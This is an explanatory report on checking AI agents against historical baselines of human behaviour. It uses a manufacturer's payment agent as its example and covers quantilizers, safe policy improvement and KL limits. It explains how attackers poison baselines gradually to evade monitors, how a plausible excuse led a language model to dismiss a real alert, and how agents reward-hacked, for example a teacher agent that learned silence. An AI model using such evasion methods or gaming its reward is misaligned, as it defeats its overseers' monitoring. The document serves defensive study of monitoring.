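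An outer limit doesn't catch drift that stays inside it, so the company also needs to track total change, in habits as well as sums of money. If 2% of payments lacked a delivery note when the company set its baseline, it could require a decision when the share reaches 5%. Someone would then have to enforce the rule or change it openly, before missing notes became too common for the software to flag as unusual.

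## Deliberate corruption of the baseline

A person can also cause drift on purpose by adding behavior to the history so that later harmful actions look normal. This is called baseline poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) distinguishes it from two other ways to defeat a detector. In a mimicry attack, a thief disguises each theft as ordinary activity without changing the baseline. In a "red herring" attack, someone sends junk to set off false alarms, hoping the operators will switch the detector off. Poisoning can let a thief do more than mimicry does, because it can expand what the baseline allows.

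### Who can add to the history

The danger to the manufacturer depends on who can add to its records, and on how much of the record they supply.

| Who | How they could corrupt the history | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| **An outsider, such as a dishonest supplier** | Sending invoices that become ordinary entries once the company pays them | They can't edit old entries, and usually supply a small share of the total |
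| **An insider** | Approving improper payments, altering old records or choosing which months the baseline covers | Access rights and colleagues' scrutiny |
| **An agent under an attacker's control** | Taking improper actions that then count as its own past | Only rules outside the baseline, if the agent supplies its whole history |
| **A dishonest or deceived reviewer** | Marking harmful activity as safe | The number of people who can give that verdict |

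Outsiders can corrupt the baseline most easily during the learning period, when the software has few records and may have turned some checks off. One forged invoice is 10% of the fourth plant's history if the plant has paid ten invoices, but only 0.01% if it has paid ten thousand.

A reviewer's verdict can matter more than any number of records, because one click on a button such as Microsoft's "Confirm safe" can prevent similar alarms in future. Microsoft limits this button to certain administrator roles, so an ordinary clerk couldn't use it. But Canale found that a plausible excuse could persuade a language model to dismiss a real alert. If a system also learned from its dismissals, one such excuse might also suppress alerts about later attacks.

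### Known cases

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning the baseline used to judge a deployed AI agent. People have poisoned other systems that learn from incoming data. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) cites reports of attacks on chatbots, antivirus engines and spam filters.

The lack of reported attacks on agent baselines is only slightly reassuring. Security companies began selling these baselines in 2025, so attackers have had little time and few targets. A successful attack would also be hard to notice, because its purpose is to prevent alarms. The evidence on how well poisoning works and how to resist it therefore comes from mathematics and simulations.

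### How far false records can move an average

Kloft and Laskov analyzed a simple detector that averages past records and flags any new record more than a distance r from the average. The detector adds each record it does not flag to the average. They assumed that an attacker knows how the detector works and what it has learned, and can add records but not alter or delete existing ones.

Suppose the manufacturer's diesel agent has spent an average of $2,000 a day over its 20 days of history, and the software flags any purchase more than $300 above that average. An accepted purchase can therefore raise an average based on n records by at most $300/n.

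If the software discards old data as new data arrive, n stays fixed. After i false records, the average has moved by at most

D = i/n

where D is the distance moved, in multiples of r. With n fixed at 20, that is $15 a day, the same as the limit on unnoticed drift in the rolling baseline. If the software keeps all its data instead, each new record counts for less than the one before, and the limit becomes

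D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

where n is the number of records at the start. The table shows how many days of false purchases the attacker would need.

| Rise in the average | Old data discarded | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| **$300** | 20 days | At least 35 days |
| **$900** | 60 days | At least 382 days |
| **$1,500** | 100 days | At least 8 years |

Keeping all past data makes large malicious changes to the baseline extremely slow, but legitimate changes become just as slow. If the manufacturer bought more trucks after several years, the average would take years to catch up. Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the purpose of updating the baseline.

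Limiting the attacker's share of the records gives stronger protection. Suppose a fraction ν of new records are false and the rest are honest. Each false record pushes the average up by at most r/n, while the honest ones pull it back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the attacker can never move it further than

D = ν/(1 − ν)

If the manufacturer pools the records of four equally busy agents and an attacker controls one of them, ν is 25% and D is one-third. The attacker can raise the average by at most $100, even after years of trying. The limit is $300 if the attacker controls two agents and $900 if the attacker controls three. If the manufacturer judges each agent only against that agent's own past, an attacker who controls an agent supplies all of its new records, and the limit disappears. The limit also disappears if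 the same malicious email misleads all four agents.

This result assumes that the detector accepts every honest record. In practice, a large enough shift would make it reject some of them, and they would stop pulling the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a chosen limit α, the detector returns to a saved safe state and temporarily stops learning. The attacker's limit then becomes

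D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With α at 0.5% and one agent in four under the attacker's control, the limit is about $102 instead of $100.

They tested these results on real web requests and 20 types of attack. To get an attack accepted, the attacker needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type. For one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The required shares were fairly small because the attacks started only slightly outside the normal range, by 6% to 18% of r. To move the average by three times r, an attacker would need 75% of the traffic.

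The limits apply only to detectors of this kind with a fixed cutoff. If the software also updates the standard deviation, false records can widen the cutoff as well as move the average. A simple novelty score is even easier to corrupt, because one accepted payment makes a bank account familiar. The manufacturer should therefore verify each new account before adding it to the baseline.

*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many false records an attacker would need to defeat three other common detection methods. A company could use such estimates to compare how well products resist this kind of attack.

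### Poisoned network traffic

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) used traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network that linked American universities, to study poisoning. Their detector learned the main patterns in one week's traffic and flagged anything in the following week that didn't fit them. The simulated attacker added extra traffic during the learning week so that it could later send a flood of traffic across the network unnoticed.

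Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker in that case could see traffic only at the point where it entered the network. An attacker who knew all the traffic, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%, but Rubinstein and colleagues considered such knowledge unrealistic.

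The detector discarded anything it had flagged before learning from the week's records, but this filter gave little protection against gradual poisoning. In a simulation where the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% within three weeks, and the filter removed only about 5% of the added traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues used artificial traffic for this test because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. On a real network, the detector might have performed poorly even without an attacker.

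*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the same pattern in software that looks for coordinated attempts to copy an AI model. The software caught a campaign 95% of the time when it arrived abruptly, but only 12% of the time when it grew during calibration.

### Using medians

An obvious response is to have the detector learn more patterns of normal traffic, but Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, reported that this didn't help. The defense in *ANTIDOTE* is to use measures that a few extreme records can't move far. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

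MAD = median of |x − median of all x|

Suppose the diesel agent spends $1,900, $1,950, $2,000, $2,050 and $2,100 on five days. The standard deviation is about $79 and the MAD is $50. If the last figure is $9,000 instead, the standard deviation rises to about $3,140, while the MAD stays at $50.

On network traffic, poisoning had much less effect on the detector that used this measure, and without poisoning the detector was about as accurate as the original.

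Medians help less when the false records aren't extreme. Suppose honest spending follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, and a fifth of the records are false, each $300 above the honest average. The false records raise the overall average by $60 and the median by about $32. The median gives no protection once false records outnumber honest ones.

The drawback of using medians is that the baseline adapts more slowly. If new trucks raise daily spending by $400 and spending is otherwise constant, a baseline that averages the past 30 days raises alarms for eight days, while one that uses the median of the same 30 days raises them for 15.

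*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with the median of recent accepted estimates, after allowing for the time that has passed. It keeps rejected estimates out of this history, so an attack that it detects can't corrupt the baseline.

But if the estimate has changed for a legitimate reason, the monitor may reject it, keep the old reference and then reject the next estimate too. Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to send 5% of harmless readings to a person, but one version of the monitor sent 14% when they set the thresholds by a standard method that ignores this effect. Calibrating on complete machine histories reduced the figure to 2.7%. The researchers assumed that attackers couldn't reach the calibration data, so their results don't show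 how well the monitor would work if the baseline were corrupt from the start.

### Poisoned fraud detectors

A thief who steals from bank customers has a reason to avoid extreme amounts. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested six fraud detectors on about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank, to which they added artificial frauds. The detectors caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but only 12% to 21% of the transfers they flagged were fraudulent.

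The researchers then simulated an attacker with access to 30 customers' accounts for two months. The detectors retrained every week or two. Any fraudulent transfer they accepted entered the training data as genuine. It also became part of that customer's history, so the next fraud looked less unusual. The attacker could therefore steal larger amounts over time.

An attacker who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million. When attackers had partial or no knowledge of it, the detectors eventually caught between 55% and 91% of their attacks, but the average amount stolen still ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000. Retraining the detectors weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference.

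These sums don't isolate the effect of poisoning, because some of the frauds would also have got past a detector that never retrained. In the simulation, only the detector could stop the thefts, but real customers might notice money missing and call the bank long before two months had passed. This setup is more realistic for harms that nobody would report, such as misuse of personnel files.

As a defense, Paladini and colleagues created artificial frauds that imitated customers' habits, labeled them as fraud and added them to the training data. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this usually cut the amount stolen by 32% to 96%, and it sometimes stopped the thefts completely. Against an attacker who knew everything, including the defense, it cut the amount by 18% to 84%. A detector that combined two learning methods was the exception, as it improved less and sometimes got worse.

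The defense also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. For the manufacturer, that would mean 323 to 521 unnecessary checks a year instead of 285. The manufacturer would also have to guess what a future theft might look like, which a baseline is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Cleaning the history

Another approach is to remove false records before the software learns from them. Paladini and colleagues tried an existing method that removes outliers but found no significant improvement, because the frauds resembled the customers' normal transfers.

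*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying difficulty a "discrimination paradox". If software can already identify the malicious records, the company doesn't need another detector. If it can't, a detector trained on the records may learn from the malicious ones. The paradox isn't absolute, because a company can clean its records months later, when it knows more. For example, the box supplier may have complained about a missing payment by then.

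Cleaning by vote uses this extra time. The manufacturer could divide a year of payments into 12 months, build a separate baseline from each, and drop any payment that most of the 12 baselines flag. If a thief was active only in March, the baselines from the other 11 months would flag the thief's payments, and they would be dropped. But the manager's monthly consulting payment appears in every month, so no baseline would flag it. The vote would also remove some legitimate records. The yearly closing of the books happens in only one month, so the other 11 baselines would flag its records for removal, and the agent's work on the closing would set off alarms every year.

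*METANOIA* monitors programs on a computer. When one does something new, it checks for suspicious signs other than novelty before choosing that activity as an example of harmless change. The manufacturer could similarly keep a payment of an ordinary amount out of the baseline if the bank details came from an unverified email. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance which signs are suspicious.

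### Limiting each source's influence

Kloft and Laskov's result suggests capping how much of the baseline any one source can supply. The manufacturer could let each supplier account for at most 5% of the records used to set a shared limit. A single dishonest supplier could then move the average by no more than about 5% of the distance to the cutoff. But if an honest supplier sends 30% of all invoices, the baseline will underrepresent its business, and its invoices may trigger more false alarms.

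The cap also depends on knowing which records come from the same source. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of a campaign to copy its models using more than 3,500 accounts. If the cap had applied to each account, that campaign could have had more than 3,500 shares. A company has more control over its own agents and suppliers, but a thief could still register several shell companies.

### Protecting the record and keeping old copies

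An insider may be able to edit the history directly. Tamper-evident logs reveal such edits, for example by giving each entry a code calculated from the entries before it, so that later codes no longer match if someone changes an old entry. Ying and colleagues assume that such logs protect their system's data. The logs would also have helped the phone company whose refunds erased parts of its call records, since staff would have had to add a correction instead of overwriting the original. An organization has to maintain the logs and prevent the people and agents they record from controlling them.

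These logs don't detect misleading behavior if it was recorded accurately. The attacker in Kloft and Laskov's analysis never edits an entry, and the manager's consulting payments really took place.

The dated copies a company keeps to measure drift can also reveal some of this corruption. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies beside the rolling ones and checking how far the alarm thresholds have moved, but leaves a full defense against poisoned calibration to future work. If the manufacturer keeps quarterly copies, it can see roughly when a change began and which records to investigate. Someone then has to work out whether each difference came from an attack or from new trucks, and the comparison can't reveal corruption older than the oldest copy.

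Reviewers' verdicts need a similar record. Microsoft keeps detections for up to 90 days, so a company that wants to re-examine an older "safe" verdict has to export the data before it is deleted. The manufacturer could record who gave each verdict and why, and require a second person to approve any verdict that stops future alarms. That would slow the handling of false alarms, but there should be far fewer of these verdicts than payments.

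To repair a poisoned baseline, the company needs the original records as well as saved copies of the baseline. If it has kept only averages and thresholds, it can return to an earlier version but can't remove the false records from a later one. Going back would also discard the legitimate behavior added since then, so the agent would again set off many of the false alarms of a cold start.

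## What safety follows from staying close to past behavior

Even if the manufacturer's history were honest and complete, with no forged records and no drift, the manufacturer would still want to know how much safety it gains by keeping an agent close to that history. Researchers have proved several results on this question, and the results differ mainly in how they define "close".

### What a list of familiar actions leaves out

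Suppose the manufacturer's clerks skipped the required second signature on one in 1,000 payments above $10,000, when a shipment was stuck and the second signer was on a plane. An envelope that lists familiar actions would include "release without a second signature", because clerks have done it. An agent could then skip the signature every time without leaving the envelope.

The list shows which actions occurred but not how often, and much of the safety in the clerks' record came from how rarely they skipped the signature. Access policies drawn from usage logs have the same weakness. Software that tracks rates would flag the agent, but only after a run of unsigned payments.

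### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent that can take an action more often than people did, but only up to a limit. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The agent ranks possible actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of past behavior, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people took each.

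In this example, the agent ranks actions by speed and q is 0.1. Releasing a payment without the second signature costs $10,000 on average, because one in ten such payments is a $100,000 mistake. The other actions cost nothing.

| Action, fastest first | Clerks | Quantilizer | Agent that always picks the fastest listed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release without a second signature** | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
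| **Phone the second signer** | 29.9% | 99% | 0% |
| **Leave it in the signer's queue** | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected cost per payment** | $10 | $100 | $10,000 |

The top tenth of the clerks' behavior is the 0.1% of cases where they skipped the signature plus 9.9% where they phoned. Multiplying both by ten gives the quantilizer's column.

The proof that costs stay limited takes two lines. Let D(a) be the share of past cases in which people took action a, Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer takes it, and C(a) its cost, which can't be negative. The quantilizer discards part of D and multiplies the rest by 1/q, so

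Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)C(a) = past expected cost / q

With a past expected cost of $10 and q = 0.1, the limit is $100. The quantilizer in the table reaches this limit because the only costly action is also the fastest. With q = 0.01, the limit would be $1,000.

The proof holds for any non-negative costs, so the company doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. It only has to know, or assume, that the average cost of the clerks' actions was tolerable. According to MIRI, quantilization is also optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. The agent never takes an action that no clerk took, which protects the company from strange shortcuts but also rules out good ideas nobody has tried.

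A company that buys its agent from a vendor usually can't change how the agent picks actions, but it could set a quota, such as letting the agent skip the second signature on at most 1% of large payments. A quota protects less than a quantilizer, which has at most a 1% chance of skipping the signature on any given payment. A thief who can influence an agent with a quota may get it to skip the signature on the forged invoice while staying within the 1%.

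### What the proof doesn't cover

The limit applies to the cost of each action, not to the total. If clerks decided ten cases a week at an expected cost of $10 each, their decisions cost the company $100 a week on average. An agent that decides 10,000 cases a week at up to $100 each could cost the company $1 million a week.

Some harms also take several steps. Suppose a theft requires three unusual actions, and clerks took each one independently in one case in 1,000. They would then take all three in one case in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, with q = 0.1, could take each action in one case in 100 and all three in one case in a million. That is 1,000 times the clerks' rate, instead of the ten times allowed for a single choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Applying the limit to whole plans would restore the factor of ten, but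 the company would then need to know how often clerks followed each complete plan. Few logs are long enough to estimate that.

Costs can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. The manufacturer might survive one mistaken payment of $100,000, but ten in the same week could leave it unable to pay wages. The average cost of a clerk's mistakes doesn't reflect that danger if clerks never made ten such mistakes in a week.

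The proof also assumes that an action costs the same whoever takes it. A clerk who skips the second signature may have recognized the supplier's voice on the phone or checked the goods in the warehouse. If an agent skips the signature without doing either, the log records the same action, but its average cost could be far above $10,000.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a less obvious assumption, that actions have no large hidden benefits. For example, phoning the second signer might prevent other mistakes. If such benefits offset the losses from skipped signatures, the clerks' record would show a small net loss even though some of their actions were dangerous. An agent that favored the dangerous actions would cause the losses without the offsetting benefits.

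Suppose hidden effects cost the company an average of $10 net per action in the past, and no action has a hidden benefit above $20. With q = 0.1, Carey's version of the theorem limits the quantilizer's average hidden loss to $280 instead of $100. If hidden benefits and harms could both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the past distribution would have a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scoring. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured only how far it leaned. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the real goal than agents trained to maximize the flawed scores. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of people's play only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The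 pinball quantilizers may have had too little to learn from, since the top tenth of 380 recorded games is only 38.

The manufacturer would have the same difficulty, because it has records of what clerks did but not the distribution behind them. An action that appears once in 1,000 records could have a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. If the true rate is one in 40,000 and the agent takes the action one time in 100, the agent does so 400 times as often as clerks would. Estimates for actions that don't appear at all are even less certain.

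### Copying the old policy where data are thin

Another approach lets the agent depart from past behavior only where there is enough evidence about the results. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts with a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a fixed set of records produced by following it. The method counts how often each action occurs in each situation. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the old probability for that action in that situation. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the best results among those recorded there at least N times.

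Suppose that when a delivery note is missing, clerks wait 60% of the time, phone the warehouse 35% of the time and pay anyway 5% of the time. The company has thousands of records of waiting and phoning but only 40 of paying anyway, and N is 200. If phoning has worked better than waiting, the new policy phones 95% of the time and pays anyway 5% of the time. Even if all 40 payments turned out well, the agent can't pay anyway more than 5% of the time.

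The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the old one by more than ζ, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2ˢ/δ)) − estimated gain

S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible total reward or loss. γ sets how much future results count. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy looks in the records. A large enough gain makes ζ negative, which guarantees a real improvement.

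The formula requires a lot of data. In a small problem with ten situations, three actions, δ = 5% and γ = 0.9 (planning about ten steps ahead), the company would need to set N at about 4.5 million to keep the first term down to a tenth of V. An action would then need that many records in a situation before the agent could take it more often. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data needed for this kind of guarantee as substantial, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) looks for ways to reduce it.

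In practice, a company would choose a much lower threshold and rely on tests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of records for each setup and compared the resulting policies. Their method beat existing ones on average and in the worst 1% of runs. They also tried a version that can take poorly documented actions less often than before, but never more often. This version has no guarantee, since a rarely used action may be important, but it did even better in most tests. With it, the manufacturer's agent could stop paying without a delivery note if the 40 records looked bad.

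The theorem assumes a fixed and finite list of situations, a known old policy, and rewards within known limits. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) relaxed the second assumption by proving guarantees for an old policy estimated from the records, which suits a company that has only its clerks' logs. In their experiments, estimating the policy reduced performance only slightly.

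"Safe" here means no worse than before on the chosen measure. If the manufacturer measures only how quickly it clears invoices, the guarantee covers speed, not theft. A new policy that keeps paying the manager's consulting firm also counts as safe, because it is no worse than the old policy, which paid the firm too.

### Closeness to a learned model

Companies that train language models often limit how far the model moves from an earlier version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

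KL(agent, trusted) = Σ P_agent(a) × ln(P_agent(a) / P_trusted(a))

Divergence is measured here in nats. An agent that always takes an action the trusted policy takes one time in 1,000 has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the trusted policy never takes that action, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the action out. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

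But nobody has the clerks' true policy, only a model trained to predict them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) showed that an agent can stay close to such a model and still do things the people would never do. Suppose the clerks would never send money to an unverified account, but the model gives that action a probability of one in 1,000 because it is uncertain. The model still matches the clerks very well, since the divergence from the clerks to the model is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence to the model but infinite divergence to the clerks.

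One in 1,000 may still be tolerable. The main theorem describes how an agent that is seeking a high reward could make such an action routine. It applies to an ideal learner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the clerks' behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the clerks well, and add a rule to it, such as "after the first invoice in a new currency, do whatever earns the most reward".
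2. Until such an invoice arrives, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other.
3. The added rule is short, so the learner must give the second program a meaningful share of the first one's weight. If the rule takes 20 bits to write, that share is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.
4. When the invoice arrives, an agent can switch to pursuing reward for good at a total cost of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. It pays this cost once, not at every action.

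Twenty bits is only an illustration, and a real rule would be longer. But the number of bits doesn't rise with the agent's lifetime, and more training data barely raises it. In a longer history, more of the simple events have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues proved that new ones keep occurring, and that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extremely slowly.

The type of limit matters. A budget of 14 nats would let the agent make a one-in-a-million switch every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied to the agent's whole lifetime of actions, would raise the probability of that switch to at most one in 100,000. If the quantilizer chose each action separately, it could multiply the probability by ten at every step, and most of that protection would disappear.

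Cohen and colleagues also trained agents based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The agents earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and each had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They learned to stay silent much of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the full reward. An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

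Ten nats corresponds to an event with odds of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a silent teacher. So the agents had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. This supports the claim that agents can exploit simple behavior to which a model still gives some probability, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the silence was harmless and Mixtral is far from an ideal learner.

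A tighter limit can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a test in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its grading in up to half of cases. Increasing the KL penalty to tighten the limit suppressed the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful learning as well. The model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of where it started.

### Asking for help when models disagree

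Cohen and colleagues propose keeping a set of plausible models of the trusted people and giving each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. For example, with three models of how clerks handle a large payment, each possible action would get the lowest of its three probabilities.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone the second signer** | 80% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
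| **Leave it in the queue** | 18% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| **Release without a second signature** | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The lowest figures add up to 90%, and the agent asks a person for help the other 10% of the time. If one of the models is correct, these figures never exceed the clerks' true probabilities, so a KL limit based on them is at least as strict as one based on the clerks. In theory, the agent asks for help less often as it learns, until requests become rare. Nobody yet knows how to compute the full method, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend substituting a handful of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

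*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that software can run today. It uses k models, at least s of which should be safe, though nobody has to know which ones. The software picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to the output, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer.

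The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. If three out of five models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000, even if the other two are malicious. The less the models agree, the more often the software gives no answer. If each of the 10 attempts has a 30% chance of success, it gives no answer about 3% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, it gives none about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs.

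This avoids relying on a single learned model, but it still requires several safe ones. If the manufacturer trained all five models on the same clerks' records, they might all allow the same shortcut in a new situation. The limit also applies to each request separately, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over several interactions.

### Setting the limit from measured results

Taylor's proof doesn't show what value to choose for a quantilizer's q. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to set a similar limit from data. The company starts with a policy that it knows is safe enough and a new one that performs better but may not be safe. It caps how many times more likely an action can be under the new policy than under the safe one.

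To choose the cap, the software takes cases handled under the safe policy, with their results, and gives more weight to those whose actions the new policy would take more often. The weighted rate of harm estimates the new policy's risk. The software starts with a very low cap, raises it step by step, and stops before the estimate passes the company's chosen limit, α. As a precaution, it adds one imaginary harmful case to the records.

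If each case is either harmful or harmless, and α is below 50%, the guarantee is

chance of harm ≤ α + (1 − α)ε

where ε is how much the cap changes, on average, when one record replaces another. With α at 1% and ε at 2%, the limit is about 3%. Because of the imaginary case, even a spotless history needs at least 99 records for an α of 1%, and about 100,000 for an α of one in 100,000.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task that resembles designing biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposed designs eventually broke the task's rules. The method kept the failure rate under control, and moderate limits, with α above 60%, also led to slightly better designs because the software wasted fewer attempts. No company would accept that many failures in its payments, though a laboratory might accept them in its designs.

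The method partly answers the objection about learned models. The manufacturer could train a model on its clerks' behavior, run it under close supervision and measure how often it does harm. That model would then serve as the safe policy, so the guarantee wouldn't depend on how well it matched the clerks. The manufacturer would need the probability the model gives to each action, which vendors may not provide.

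However, the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, so it doesn't show that any particular payment is safe. It also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the recorded ones. The first invoice in a new currency breaks that assumption, and the company would have to collect new results before relying on the cap again.

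## Whether past human conduct is a legitimate standard

The mathematical guarantees limit how much worse an agent can do than the people whose conduct it follows. They don't show that those people behaved well, or that anyone with the authority to approve their conduct did so. A manager might let an agent do something because the clerks have always done it. Whether that is a good reason depends on why the clerks did it.

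### What practice has in its favor

Written rules leave much out. Suppose the manufacturer's manual says to pay invoices in the order they arrive, but the clerks always pay one small tool shop first. The shop's owner can't cover wages if the money comes late, and no other shop will repair the manufacturer's old press on a Sunday. Nobody wrote this down. An agent that followed the manual might pay the shop late and lose the company its weekend repairs, while one that learned from the payment record would pay the shop promptly without knowing why it mattered.

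Trade unions exploit this gap between rules and practice. In a work-to-rule protest, staff do exactly what the written rules require and nothing more, and the work slows down because so much of it depends on things the rules omit. The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues more broadly that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central planner could collect it all. His subject was prices, but an accounts office has such knowledge too. The payment record contains only the result of that knowledge. If the owner sells the tool shop to a large chain, the clerks will stop hurrying, but an agent that copies their old habit will keep hurrying.

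People also plan around what an organization usually does. The box supplier expects its money in the first week of the month. An employee who has claimed the same train fare for five years could fairly complain if an agent rejected the next claim without warning. American commercial law protects some of these expectations. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted, courts can use the parties' earlier dealings and the usual practice of their trade to interpret a contract.

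People's reliance on a practice is a better reason to warn them before it changes than to keep it forever. Reliance also counts for little if the practice was improper, as with the monthly payment that the manager's consulting firm has come to depend on.

### When many decisions are better than one

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that people do better to rely on the accumulated reason of many generations than on their own limited reason. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet had published a theorem that supports a version of this claim. If people choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and this advantage grows with the number of people.

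Suppose eleven clerks each consider whether a phone call is enough to confirm a supplier's new bank account, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.75

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k clerks from eleven. The result depends heavily on the two conditions, as the table shows.

| How the eleven clerks decide | Chance that the majority is right |
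|---|---|
| **Independently, each right 60% of the time** | 75% |
| **Each later clerk copies the first half the time** | 62% |
| **All ten later clerks copy the first** | 60% |
| **Independently, each right 40% of the time** | 25% |

Copying half the time removes nearly all the benefit of having eleven clerks. If each clerk is wrong more often than right, adding clerks makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 independent clerks, the majority would be right about 98% of the time if each had a 60% chance of being right, and about 2% of the time if each had a 40% chance.

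Office clerks copy each other. New clerks learn from experienced ones, and anyone unsure about an invoice looks up what happened last time. A ledger with eleven approvals therefore looks the same whether the clerks judged each invoice independently or followed an earlier decision. Agents make this problem worse, because 10,000 approvals from one model may contain little more independent judgment than a single approval.

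The theorem also applies only when everyone is answering the same question and that question has a right answer. Sixty past payments to the box supplier involved separate judgments about sixty different deliveries. They are good evidence that the supplier is usually honest, but none of those judgments was about whether today's boxes arrived. The argument works better for general questions, such as whether a phone call is enough, that clerks have faced many times and whose results they later saw.

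The manufacturer could check how much independent judgment its record contains by giving eleven clerks the same twenty difficult invoices, without showing them earlier approvals or each other's answers. If they agree far less often than in the ledger, much of the apparent consensus was copying. Even if they do agree, they may all be under the same pressure to give the wrong answer.

### Misconduct among peers

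David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The American bank Wells Fargo is an expensive example of why the step needs explaining.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, traces the misconduct to pressure to sell. The retail division set goals for how many products, such as accounts and credit cards, its staff sold. People inside the bank called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers ranked employees, branches and districts against one another, in some cases daily.

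Some employees met their goals by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Others used "simulated funding", moving a customer's money into a new account so that the account appeared to be in use. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such violations.

An honest employee who followed the example of successful colleagues would have learned improper sales practices. Senior leaders held up one region as a model, and several witnesses said managers there encouraged staff to sell customers duplicate accounts they didn't need. For a sales campaign each January, staff often held back December accounts to count them toward January's targets. A separate baseline for each month would have made the January surge look normal. The judgments of eleven of these bankers wouldn't have been independent either, because the same sales goals were pushing them all toward the same mistake.

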